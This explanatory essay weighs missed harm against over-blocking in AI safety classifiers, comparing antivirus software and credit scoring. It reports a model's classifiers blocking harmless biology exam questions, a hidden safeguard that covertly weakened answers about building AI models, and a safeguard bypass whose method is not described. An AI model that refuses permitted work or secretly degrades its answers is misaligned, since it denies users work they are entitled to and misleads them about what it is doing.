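A vendor can also decide, without realizing it, how much worse a miss is than a false positive. As with Perspective's scores, a score of 0.5 from a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples corresponds to a much lower probability of harm where harm is rare. If one real request in 1,000 is harmful, that probability is 0.1%, so a vendor that blocks at 0.5 is acting as if a miss were 999 times as bad as a false positive. To block at a 1% probability of harm, it would need a threshold of about 0.91.

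The mix of safe and unsafe content in training data can affect how much a classifier misses and how much it wrongly blocks. *TWGuard* (2026) describes a guard model for Taiwan that was trained in two versions. The developers trained one on data with 7.2% unsafe content, the share they had found, and the other on balanced data. The first version produced fewer false positives but caught slightly less of the unsafe content.

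### Who pays for each error

The costs fall on four parties, and the vendor is often the last to feel them.

| | Harmless request blocked | Harmful request let through |
|---|---|---|
| User | Gets no answer, or a weaker one | Gets what they asked for, which may hurt them |
| Third party | Usually loses nothing | May suffer poisoning, fraud or abuse |
| Deployer | Gets complaints and loses business | Gets bad publicity or a lawsuit, if someone traces the harm |
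| Vendor | May lose the deployer's contract | May lose the contract or face a regulator, if someone traces the harm |

When a pharmacy's chatbot blocks a mother's question about paracetamol, she suffers most of the harm. If it helps a poisoner, the victim does, and has no contract with the pharmacy or the classifier vendor. Either mistake hurts the vendor only if it leads to a cancelled contract, a lawsuit or a government order.

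Complaints alert deployers to false positives fairly well. In the earlier example of a million requests, the classifier blocks 9,990 harmless requests a day and misses 100 harmful ones. If one wrongly blocked user in 100 complains, the deployer hears about 100 false positives a day. It may hear about none of the misses, because the users who sent those requests are satisfied. False positives can also lose a classifier's makers users. Discourse looked for a replacement for Detoxify because it flagged too much on relaxed forums.

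Deployers dislike waiting for a verdict, which also gives vendors a reason to accept more missed harm. A vendor can offer a smaller, faster classifier that may miss more, or let requests through when a check takes too long, as Azure's filter does.

A vendor can look for misses itself, but doing so may also put off some customers. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, partly to find new attacks and partly to find false positives. Customers who want their data deleted immediately may prefer a vendor that searches less thoroughly.

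Other pressures favour over-blocking. A dangerous answer is more newsworthy than a refused homework question, and a family can sue over a death, while a user who was refused an answer has little to sue for. Regulators are also more likely to act when a classifier misses harm, since preventing that harm can be their job.

The people a classifier blocks may also have no say in who supplies it. If a school buys a chatbot for its pupils, parents will complain to the school when the chatbot says something obscene, but a pupil who can't get help with an essay on the Holocaust can't cancel the contract. The school may want more blocking than its pupils do, and the vendor has a strong incentive to provide it.

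### How test scores hide the choice

Common benchmark scores can hide whether a vendor prefers to miss harm or to block too much. Gadzi Język, a Polish test set used to compare safety classifiers, has 520 items, of which 505 concern crime and none are harmless. A classifier that labelled every item as crime would catch all the crime with a precision of 97.1%, so the test can't expose over-blocking. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on one such classifier, points out this defect. The classifier's developers reset its thresholds on a mix of harmful and harmless text and reported a false positive rate of 5.5%. They found no setting that both beat a rival called Sójka on Gadzi Język and kept false positives low.

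Sójka's own developers, by contrast, decided that keeping users' trust was worth missing more harmful content. *Bielik Guard* (2026) reports that their newer versions caught between 4 and 15 percentage points less of the harmful content on the same benchmark, but wrongly flagged only 0.63% to 0.73% of prompts from real users, compared with 4.70% for another Polish classifier. That choice may be right for a general chatbot, but a buyer who compared classifiers by how much they caught on Gadzi Język would have ranked Sójka lower because of it.

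Another popular score, ROC AUC, measures how well a classifier ranks harmful items above harmless ones across all thresholds. Sójka's score stayed between 95.9% and 98.0% across versions, so buyers could not tell from it that misses had risen. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* points out that ROC AUC also stays the same when harm becomes rarer, even though precision can fall more than tenfold. The paper recommends that developers state how common they assumed harm to be whenever they report precision.

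A vendor can make its classifier look better than it is with an accurate figure, such as a low false positive rate for a classifier that misses many attacks or a high detection rate for one that blocks too much. Buyers need both error rates, measured at the threshold they will use.

### One default, many customers

Even an honest vendor can't choose one threshold that suits every customer. Suppose a miss is 9 times as bad as a false positive for a joke-writing app, 99 times as bad for a pharmacy and 999 times as bad for a company that sells laboratory equipment. They should then block content when the estimated probability of harm exceeds 10%, 1% and 0.1% respectively. A default of 1% suits the pharmacy, but makes the joke app block too much and the equipment seller too little.

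Deployers can change many defaults, but a deployer that has never measured how missed harm and overblocking affect it has no obvious reason to. Deployers that keep a default adopt the vendor's guess about how to balance the two, so they tend to err in the same direction.

The alternative is to tune one classifier separately for each use. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) does this with a detector of malicious code packages, adjusting it to catch as much as possible in one setting and to raise as few false alarms as possible in another. The detector ran at a false positive rate of 1% in the experiments, but at 0.1% when vetting packages on PyPI, the public library of Python software. The lower rate means 10 false alarms to check for every 10,000 harmless packages, instead of 100.

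### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic built the classifiers for its own model, Fable 5, so the case shows how a company tunes a classifier under pressure rather than how a market of vendors behaves. An in-house developer also has more at stake than an outside vendor, because it can lose sales of the model if the classifier is badly tuned.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers to flag some requests that were probably harmless. It made this "safety margin" much wider than in any earlier launch. In biology, it blocked almost every query.

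Anthropic argued that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Over-blocking therefore let the company start selling the model sooner. This seriously hindered biologists, but customers who wanted help with software or spreadsheets got a better model earlier.

The margin also helps catch requests that attackers have reworded to look safer. The cost rule doesn't account for this because it takes the probability of harm as given. If rewording lowers the classifier's estimate from 20% to 2%, a 10% threshold will miss the request, but a 1% threshold will still catch it.

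Anthropic's launch figure, under 5% of sessions on average, doesn't show how often the classifiers interrupted biology sessions. If 4% of sessions involved biology and the classifiers interrupted every one, the average could still be under 5%. An anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 harmless exam questions to the model. The safeguards blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. This was a small test by an unknown author at a single point in time, though the pattern fits what Anthropic said it had done.

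*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) also found refusal rates well above 5% on standard medical exam questions and on routine descriptions of patients with inherited metabolic diseases. The researchers could not tell from outside Anthropic whether its biology classifier caused the refusals.

Complaints began within hours of Fable 5's launch. The loudest were about a hidden safeguard that deliberately weakened the model's answers to some requests about building advanced AI models. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards in general "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

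In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because attackers can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. Making the safeguard visible in response to complaints probably meant more over-blocking, at least for a while, but users could now see when they were blocked and take their question elsewhere.

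A miss had far larger consequences in June. Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. After learning of the report, the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12 to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and general access to Fable 5 resumed on July 1.

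Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the claim, says that weaker models, including some from competitors, could do what Fable 5 did in the report. If it is right, the miss did little harm to anyone except Anthropic, which lost nearly three weeks of sales of its best model. It lost those sales because of who found the miss and how the government reacted.

Before the relaunch, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the new classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure covers only the reported method and doesn't measure how many other attacks the classifier would miss.

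In August, Anthropic changed its biology classifier, which cut switches to a weaker model by about 85%. It rewrote the rules that describe what the classifier should catch, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier on new data. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve either medicine or weapons), but gives no miss rate. The change may not have added many misses, because the old classifier was blocking questions about lab results and school biology that carried almost no risk. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained largely off limits.

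Anthropic took under three weeks to respond to the government's order and about two months to reduce overblocking for biology users. This is only weak evidence that it worried more about missing harm than about blocking too much, because blocking one known method is easier than teaching a classifier to tell medicine from weapons research.

Some users also have to pay for blocked requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the company charges for requests that its biology classifier stops before any answer appears. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and the company says false positives are rarest in the categories it charges for. Even so, charging for a wrongly blocked request moves part of the cost of that error from the company to the user, which weakens the company's reason to avoid the error.

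### When the inspected choose the inspector

The strongest evidence on what changes such incentives comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the client. With the regulator's help, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

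The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants around two cities under new rules for two years. They assigned each plant under the new rules an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central pool. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) was enough to cover the work, whereas other plants reported paying about 24,000. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings during unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more, with fees ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

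Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly at the plants covered by the new ones, so the reform changed how existing auditors behaved rather than only attracting more honest ones.

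The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made almost all the cuts. J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Gujarat extended random assignment across the state in 2015.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they could not separate the effects of each. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries.

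Competition can make vehicle inspectors more lenient when customers want leniency. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett et al., 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 US facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found that false reporting in Chile began as soon as an inspector had a competitor. Giving each local market to a single inspector lowered approval rates and emissions without making the service worse.

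Having fewer vendors, and so less competition, would reduce misses if deployers shopped for safety classifiers as drivers shop for inspections, but deployers have more reason to want an accurate test. A deployer suffers from at least some of the harm its classifier misses, while a driver gains nothing from accuracy. Deployers are most like drivers when they need a classifier only to satisfy a law or an insurer, since they may then want the cheapest and most lenient one that qualifies. Concentration doesn't guarantee strictness either. Duflo and colleagues note that recent US experience with very concentrated markets is discouraging, and credit ratings, which issuers pay for, are a well-known example.

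Gujarat's reform would be hard to apply directly to classifier vendors. A vendor that sets a lenient threshold is making a choice, not filing a false report, and people disagree about what counts as harmful far more than engineers disagree about particles in smoke. Assigning vendors at random would also give some deployers a classifier that doesn't cover their language or subject. The reform fits the people who test classifiers better. A regulator or an industry fund could choose the testers, pay them a flat fee and have someone else repeat part of their work. The testers would need to penalise false alarms as well as missed harm, as some antivirus tests do, or a vendor could get a perfect score by blocking everything.

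Misses would take more effort to find than the false readings in Gujarat, which made up more than a quarter of all readings. In the million-request example, only about one allowed request in 9,900 is a miss, so a tester who checked 10,000 of them at random would expect to find about one. Testers would do better to add requests known to be harmful to the traffic and count how many get through. They could measure false positives by checking a random sample of blocked requests.

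## What does antivirus software show?

A second antivirus product often catches what the first one misses, and one vendor's bad update can disable millions of computers in a day. Products with different names can also make nearly identical decisions, so a buyer who counts brands may overestimate how much protection a second product adds.

An antivirus program looks for malicious software, or malware, in the files on a computer. Like a safety classifier, it can block something harmless or miss something harmful, and vendors update it constantly because attackers keep changing their methods. Many people also use whichever product is the default. Windows includes Microsoft's own antivirus, and Microsoft said in April 2026 that most users don't need another, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft quietly reveals whether you need a third party antivirus software* (2026).

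### McAfee's false positive

On April 21, 2010, the security company McAfee released an update that wrongly flagged svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run, as a virus. Krebs on Security (2010) reported that when McAfee's program tried to remove or isolate the file, computers running one version of Windows XP restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. McAfee withdrew the update from its corporate download servers within five hours, but this did not fix machines that had already installed it.

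Many companies used a McAfee tool to send updates to all their computers at once. The tool appears to have spread the bad file faster, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, and it could not deliver the fix because the affected computers had lost their network connection.

McAfee blamed a recent change to its testing environment, according to AFP's *McAfee: rogue anti-virus slipped quality controls* (2010). 404 Tech Support (2010), a blog covering a presentation by McAfee, reported that an engineer had altered the test set-up to match a defence customer's computers and nobody had changed it back, so the tests did not reveal the problem on ordinary machines.

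McAfee first estimated that the update had affected less than 0.5% of its customers, though they included hospitals, universities and the chipmaker Intel. Prince (2010) reported in *McAfee Offers to Reimburse Users Affected by Buggy Security Update* that the company offered to reimburse "reasonable expenses" and extend affected customers' subscriptions by two years for free. According to CRN's *McAfee Q1 Profits Decrease On Delayed Deals, Botched Antivirus Update*, McAfee's chief executive expected the incident to cost at least one or two cents a share.

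Security firms rarely paid such compensation for damage from false positives, though several had offered customers insurance against malware that got past their products, according to Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010). McAfee's customers could see what had gone wrong and who had caused it, but someone whose question a chatbot wrongly blocks may not know that a classifier was involved.

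### CrowdStrike's missing input

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon to businesses. On July 19, 2024, it released an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, as Doan and Day (2024) reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%*. Microsoft attributed the wide disruption to CrowdStrike's use by large organisations that run critical services, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices*. A vendor's share of machines can therefore be a poor guide to how much harm its failure would do.

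CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault. Falcon compares activity on a computer with rules that CrowdStrike sends out frequently in small files. In February 2024 the company introduced a new type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate with each other. Its definition listed 21 inputs that a rule could check, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20.

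This did no harm at first because every rule of the new type had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the 21st position, so Falcon never tried to read the missing input. The July update contained the first rule that required a particular value there. Falcon tried to read a 21st input, read past the end of the list in memory, and crashed. Because Falcon ran partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, Windows crashed with it.

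CrowdStrike had several chances to catch the mistake:

| Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| Automated tests during development | All 12 test cases had a wildcard in the 21st position |
| Stress test of the new rule type | The test rule accepted any value, so it did not trigger the crash |
| Automatic validation of each new rule | The validator assumed that the software would supply 21 inputs |
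| Earlier releases to customers | Those rules also had a wildcard in the 21st position |

These checks resemble the students' programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, which failed together because different people had made the same mistake. A fifth check with a wildcard in the same place would not have helped. CrowdStrike needed a test that put a specific value in each position, and it has since added one.

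### Releasing updates in stages

A vendor can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a small group of machines first, waiting to check for problems, and then sending it to successively larger groups. CrowdStrike concluded that it should have released each new set of rules this way. If it had started with 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The wait could have been short, because the faulty rule crashed a computer the next time Windows reported the relevant kind of activity.

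Waiting delays new protection for most customers, which matters most when an attack is spreading quickly. Often, though, a few hours would make little difference, because detecting new malware can take weeks. Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian of the University of Michigan found that McAfee took about 48 days on average to detect a new piece of malware, counting only the malware it eventually detected (*CloudAV: N-Version Antivirus in the Network Cloud*).

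Safety classifier vendors could release their updates in stages too, and would quickly notice a crash or a jump in blocked requests. They would be much less likely to notice a rise in missed harmful content, which users seldom report, unless they tested each update on content already known to be harmful.

About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online by July 29, ten days after the crash. CrowdStrike now releases its rule updates in stages and lets customers choose when and where to install them. It also made the software check how many inputs it has before reading one, and hired two outside firms to review its code.

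Microsoft now also requires members of its antivirus partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results, according to its *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), in which CrowdStrike says it meets the new standards. Microsoft has built a way for security products to run outside the kernel, so that a crash is less likely to bring down the whole computer. This became generally available on November 17, 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next*. In 2025 Microsoft still let vendors stay in the kernel, according to CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*.

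These reforms make one vendor's failure less damaging without requiring any customer to buy from a second vendor. But they depended on Microsoft, which controls Windows and could set conditions for everyone who sells security software for it. Microsoft also competes with those sellers. No single company has the same control over the products that use safety classifiers, although a large cloud provider could set similar conditions for the classifiers it hosts.

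### What extra engines caught

The detection software inside an antivirus product is called an engine. Oberheide and colleagues built CloudAV, a system that used ten antivirus engines and two tools that watch how a program behaves. A small program on each computer sent any new file to a central service, where the engines examined it in parallel. They tested the ten antivirus engines on 7,220 pieces of malware collected over a year, with every engine updated the day after collection ended. The table shows the average share of malware detected when using different numbers of engines, counting a file as detected if any engine flagged it.

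| Malware collected in the | 1 engine | 2 engines | 3 engines | 5 engines | 10 engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past 3 months | 73.9% | 87.7% | 92.0% | 94.8% | 96.7% |
| Past month | 63.1% | 81.0% | 87.8% | 92.4% | 95.0% |
| Past week | 59.6% | 77.6% | 84.8% | 90.5% | 94.4% |

Adding a second antivirus engine improved detection the most. For the newest malware, it raised detection by 18 percentage points, while going from five engines to ten added only about four.

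The engines' misses overlapped, as expected from the joint-failure formula. Two engines together missed 22.4% of the past week's malware, compared with about 16% if their misses had been independent. The gap grew with more engines. If the misses of all ten engines had been independent, they would together have missed about 1 in 18,000 samples, but they missed 1 in 18. The researchers collected about 20 samples a day, so that last figure probably rests on only about eight files, but it is still about a thousand times the rate expected under independence.

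Which engines a buyer combined mattered as much as how many, so a rule that only counted engines would have missed large differences between combinations of the same size. The best single engine caught about 79% of the past week's malware, while the worst combination of three caught 69.1% and the best combination of three caught 93.6%. Adding ClamAV, a free engine that did poorly alone, raised Avast's detection of that malware by 24.6% but Kaspersky's by only 2.3%.

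More engines can also mean more false positives. Oberheide and colleagues collected 12 harmless files, such as printer drivers, that at least one engine had flagged. Requiring two engines to agree before blocking a file left five of these false positives, and requiring four left none. Detection across the full year's malware fell only from 97.7% to 93.9%, still well above the 83% that a single engine managed. An organisation with enough engines may therefore be able to reduce both missed malware and false positives. But 12 hand-collected files can't show how often false positives happen in ordinary use.

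With CloudAV, administrators could fix a false positive themselves within minutes by adding the file to a list of approved programs, whereas a vendor might take weeks to correct its engine.

### When two engines missed nothing

In *Diversity for Security* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues studied 1,599 pieces of malware that a network of decoy computers had collected in 2008. They used results from VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many vendors' engines, and rechecked each file daily for up to 30 days. They dropped the six of the 32 engines that missed more than 10%, so that weak products would not exaggerate the benefit of adding another engine.

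None of the remaining 26 engines caught every file on every day by itself. But 80 of the 325 possible pairs did (about 25%), as did 52% of groups of three and 99% of groups of eight. No file got past more than 14 engines on any one day, so every group of 15 caught every file.

These results look better than CloudAV's largely because the malware was easier to detect. Half of the original 32 engines missed less than 1% of it, and the best missed malware in about 13 of nearly 48,000 daily checks. A customer who already had that engine would have gained almost nothing from adding a second. Many of the files may also have been slightly altered copies of one another, and VirusTotal shares the files it receives with vendors, which helps them catch up. Bishop and colleagues had no harmless files in their data, so they could not measure how many false positives the extra engines would have added.

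The researchers found that using two engines had another benefit, which a single test would miss. Vendors took different amounts of time to recognise the same malware, so a customer with two engines was exposed only until the faster vendor reacted. Engines also sometimes stopped detecting malware they had previously caught, perhaps because the vendor had deleted an old rule. A second engine could cover for such an unannounced change unless its vendor had made the same one.

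### One engine under several names

An antivirus company can license another company's engine and sell it under its own brand. ZoneAlarm, for example, has used Kaspersky's. A customer who bought both products for variety would get much less variety than they might expect from two brands.

For *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues submitted 14,423 files to VirusTotal every day for more than a year and compared the verdicts of 65 engines to find products that behave alike. Six products from different companies, including Bitdefender, G Data and Emsisoft, formed a tight group in which any two gave nearly identical series of verdicts on about 98% of the files. When the researchers repeated the test on Android apps, five of the six again behaved alike, but the sixth, from ESET, did not.

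Shared engines may explain some of these groups, and mergers explain others, such as Avast and AVG. Vendors may also copy one another's verdicts. Kaspersky reported in 2010 that it had deliberately labelled some harmless files as malicious, and that other vendors' products soon began to flag the same files. Zhu and colleagues found engines that often changed their verdicts shortly after others changed theirs, but they caution that this doesn't prove copying. Two vendors might be using the same outside list of malicious files, with one reacting more slowly.

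The overlap can undermine a vote, whatever its cause. Under CloudAV's strictest rule, four engines had to flag a file before the system blocked it. If six engines in such a system belonged to a group whose verdicts move together, a single mistake could produce six votes and block a file that no independent engine had flagged. Zhu and colleagues recommend giving less weight to engines in such groups.

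Voting still made the overall verdict more stable. When one engine was enough to label a file malicious, 41.6% of the files changed status at some point during the year, compared with only 3.1% when two had to agree. Many of the changes by individual engines lasted just a day, so requiring a second engine to agree often kept a brief error from affecting the result. A stable verdict can still be wrong, and most of the files had no independently confirmed label.

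### What test laboratories count

Independent laboratories test antivirus products for false alarms as well as misses. *VB100 comparative review on Windows XP SP3* (Hawes, 2011) describes how the magazine Virus Bulletin tested 69 products for its VB100 award in April 2011. Fortinet's product failed because of one false positive (Virus Bulletin, 2011), and another product failed with 19 false positives and 373 misses. A vendor therefore could not win the award by flagging everything, a strategy that could succeed on the Polish crime benchmark because it contained no harmless text.

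Other laboratories count false alarms too. AV-TEST's usability results in 2010 included them, along with how much a product slowed the computer (AV-TEST's *McAfee Internet Security 2010*). Ten years later, *TOP3 2020*, Kaspersky's summary of test results, listed tests by several laboratories, all of which measured false alarms.

It is hard to tell how far the tests changed vendors' behaviour, because vendors also lose customers when their products block ordinary programs. Zhu and colleagues found a pattern that fits both explanations when they compared 36 vendors' desktop products with the same vendors' engines on VirusTotal. For 26 vendors, a larger share of the files flagged by the desktop product were malicious than of those flagged by its VirusTotal engine. For 25, the VirusTotal engine caught more of the malware. Vendors therefore seem more cautious about false alarms on customers' own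 computers, where false alarms do the most damage. The comparison used only 356 files, and all the malware was ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

The comparison also suggests that a safety classifier vendor may run one configuration on a public testing site and another in its product. Testers therefore need to examine the version and settings that deployers use.

### Losing a vendor

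Governments can also force a vendor out of a market. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. The ban also cut off updates at the end of September. Kaspersky arranged for many of its American customers to move to another product, UltraAV, and some were surprised to find that it had installed automatically on their computers.

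Customers could not rely on the old program for long, because antivirus software quickly becomes less effective without updates. Even with current updates, the average engine in the CloudAV study caught 82% of malware from the whole year but only 52% of malware that was a day old. A safety classifier would probably become less effective more slowly, since most harmful requests are not new, but it would gradually miss more of them as people found new ways to disguise them.

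CloudAV's design would have made such a move easier. The program on each computer only collected files and enforced the result, so an administrator could replace an engine on the central service without changing anything on the computers. A deployer can prepare similarly by keeping its own software between its product and the vendor's classifier. After switching vendors, it would still have to choose new thresholds, because two vendors' scores seldom mean the same thing.

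### Two products on every computer, or one on each half

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues write in *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* that security experts often recommend using several different detectors, but that there is little evidence on how well this works in practice. Some companies have chosen variety voluntarily. For example, email filters with several antivirus engines had been on sale for years by 2011.

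The price depends partly on the choice of engines. Most of those in CloudAV required paid licences, but four were free for at least some uses. Together those four caught 88% of the past week's malware, more than any single engine. A company would probably still have needed paid licences for some of the four.

Running two antivirus products also exposes a computer to bad updates from both vendors. Suppose each vendor independently has a 1% chance per year of releasing an update that disables every computer it reaches. A hospital that installs both products on all its computers has a 1.99% chance of losing them all, up from 1% with one product. If it instead puts one product on half of its computers and the other on the rest, its chance of losing them all falls to 0.01%, although it has a 1.98% chance of losing exactly half. But each computer then has only one detector, so the hospital gives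 up the extra detection that CloudAV measured.

CloudAV avoided much of this conflict by running its engines on central servers, in separate virtual machines. If one engine crashed, the others could continue and nobody's computer would go down. But every computer then depended on the central service, and administrators had to decide whether people could open new files when their computers couldn't reach it.

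### Where the comparison breaks down

People usually agree more easily on what counts as malware than on what counts as a harmful request. Zhu and colleagues could run each piece of ransomware and watch it encrypt files. Nobody can check a question about paracetamol that way, because the harm depends on who is asking and why. The harm from some software also depends on who is using it. Several CloudAV engines flagged PsExec, a remote-control tool that both administrators and attackers use, and the researchers had to check who had run it before concluding that it was harmless.

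Running many engines also takes less computation when the same files recur. Computers in one university lab launched about 1,300 different programs a total of about 615,000 times in a month, so CloudAV could examine each program once and reuse the result more than 99% of the time. But people phrase their questions to chatbots in so many different ways that a deployer with ten classifiers would have to run all ten on almost every message.

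A failed safety classifier usually does less damage than failed antivirus software and is easier to repair. It might block every request to a chatbot, but it won't stop a hospital's computers from starting. A vendor that hosts its classifier can restore the previous version for everyone at once, whereas McAfee could not reach many of the computers it had disabled.

But a safety classifier's failures can be much harder to notice. McAfee's customers reported crashes within hours, while Anthropic's filters stayed off on one stream of traffic for eleven months.

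## What do credit scores and credit ratings show?

A second credit score or rating makes lending safer if someone has to consider both, but it can make lending riskier if whoever wants the loan approved can choose which one counts. US mortgage lenders recently gained this choice, and bond issuers have long had it.

A credit score is a number that estimates how likely a consumer is to repay, and lenders buy it. A credit rating is a grade, such as AAA, for the risk that a company or bank will default on a bond it issued, and the issuer usually pays for the rating.

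### FICO's place in mortgage lending

The company FICO calculates credit scores from records that three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep on consumers. It came to dominate credit scoring for US mortgages because of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large companies that buy home loans from lenders and guarantee them for investors. For decades they accepted scores from only one model, Classic FICO, according to *Credit Scores* (2026), a page from their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Lenders therefore had to buy that score to sell them a loan.

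The agency's director, Bill Pulte, says FICO has raised its price per score by 1,800% since 2020 (Bolivar, 2026, *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*). FICO said in October 2026 that it would hold its wholesale mortgage price at $10 for lenders and brokers in its preferred programme. At that price, Pulte's figure would imply about 53 cents per score in 2020. But FICO's fee has been a small part of the bill. An opinion piece in National Mortgage News put the price of a report from all three bureaus at $80 to $100, of which about $15 went to FICO.

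FICO now has a competitor in this market. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began accepting VantageScore 4.0 from a group of lenders in spring 2026 and from all approved lenders that September. According to *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026), VantageScore had passed that share by late November.

The three credit bureaus created VantageScore and also supply the records behind FICO's scores. A lender that uses both scores therefore relies on two formulas but the same data, much like a deployer whose two safety classifiers were trained on the same dataset.

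### Three weeks of wrong scores

A fault at Equifax in 2022 shows that errors can arise in the systems that prepare data for a scoring formula. On March 17 the company changed the code on a server that prepares consumers' records for scoring. The new code used a fixed date instead of the current one in calculations that depend on dates, such as those concerning late payments. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, found in *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* that Equifax had put "test code" into live use.

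FICO's formula worked as designed, but its inputs were wrong. Equifax also sold some of those inputs directly to customers. In its order against the company, CFPB (2025) noted that scores other companies calculated from them may have been wrong too. Buying a second score would not have helped a lender if both scores relied on the faulty inputs.

Equifax began investigating after five days and fully fixed the fault on April 8. It concluded that more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores fell by 25 points or more. Equifax had said in August 2022 that fewer than 300,000 people had a shift of at least 25 points, but that figure may include scores that rose.

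The effects varied by lender. One big bank reported that 18% of its applicants had wrong scores, off by 8 points on average, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office. Equifax told Freddie Mac that about 12% of the scores it released between March 17 and April 6 might be wrong, finanzen.at reported. Freddie Mac told its clients on June 1, nearly eight weeks after the fix. A score that is 15 points too low looks like any other, so a borrower who got a worse interest rate had no obvious reason to suspect an error.

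The cases that followed took more than four years:

| Case | Amount | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| New York settlement | $725,000 | about 77,000 in the state |
| Pennsylvania settlement, 2024 | $485,000 | about 51,000 in the state |
| Federal penalty, 2025 | $15 million | nationwide; also covers mishandled disputes |
| Class action settlement, 2026 | $100 million | about 4 million nationwide |

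The New York figures come from National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* and the Pennsylvania figures from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024). Each state settlement equals about $9.50 per affected resident. A court gave the class settlement preliminary approval on August 17, 2026, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). That settlement equals $25 a person before legal fees, but only people who file claims will share the money. Equifax denies breaking the law and says the fault did not affect the information in credit reports, according to AJC's *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026).

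### The three-bureau rule

Mortgage borrowers had some protection from the fault because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac require a report from each of the three bureaus. When all three scores are available, the lender uses the middle one.

Suppose a borrower's correct scores are 700, 710 and 720, and Equifax supplies the 710. If a fault lowers that score to 685, the middle score becomes 700, so the borrower loses 10 points instead of 25. If Equifax had supplied the 700, the same fault would not have changed the middle score. However wrong one bureau is, the middle score stays between the other two bureaus' scores. A credit card company that bought only Equifax's score would have used a score that was 25 points too low.

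This rule works because the lender can't discard a report it dislikes. But it also guarantees each bureau a sale on every such mortgage, so the bureaus have little reason to compete on price. According to Bolivar, brokers reported in January 2026 that a set of three reports cost more than $200.

In 2022 the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced that it would reduce the number of credit reports it requires from three to two (FHFA 2022), but it had not done so by October 2026. The credit bureaus' trade association, whose members sell the reports, calls three reports critical to the industry's safety. The Mortgage Bankers Association wants the agency to require only one score for borrowers who score 700 or higher.

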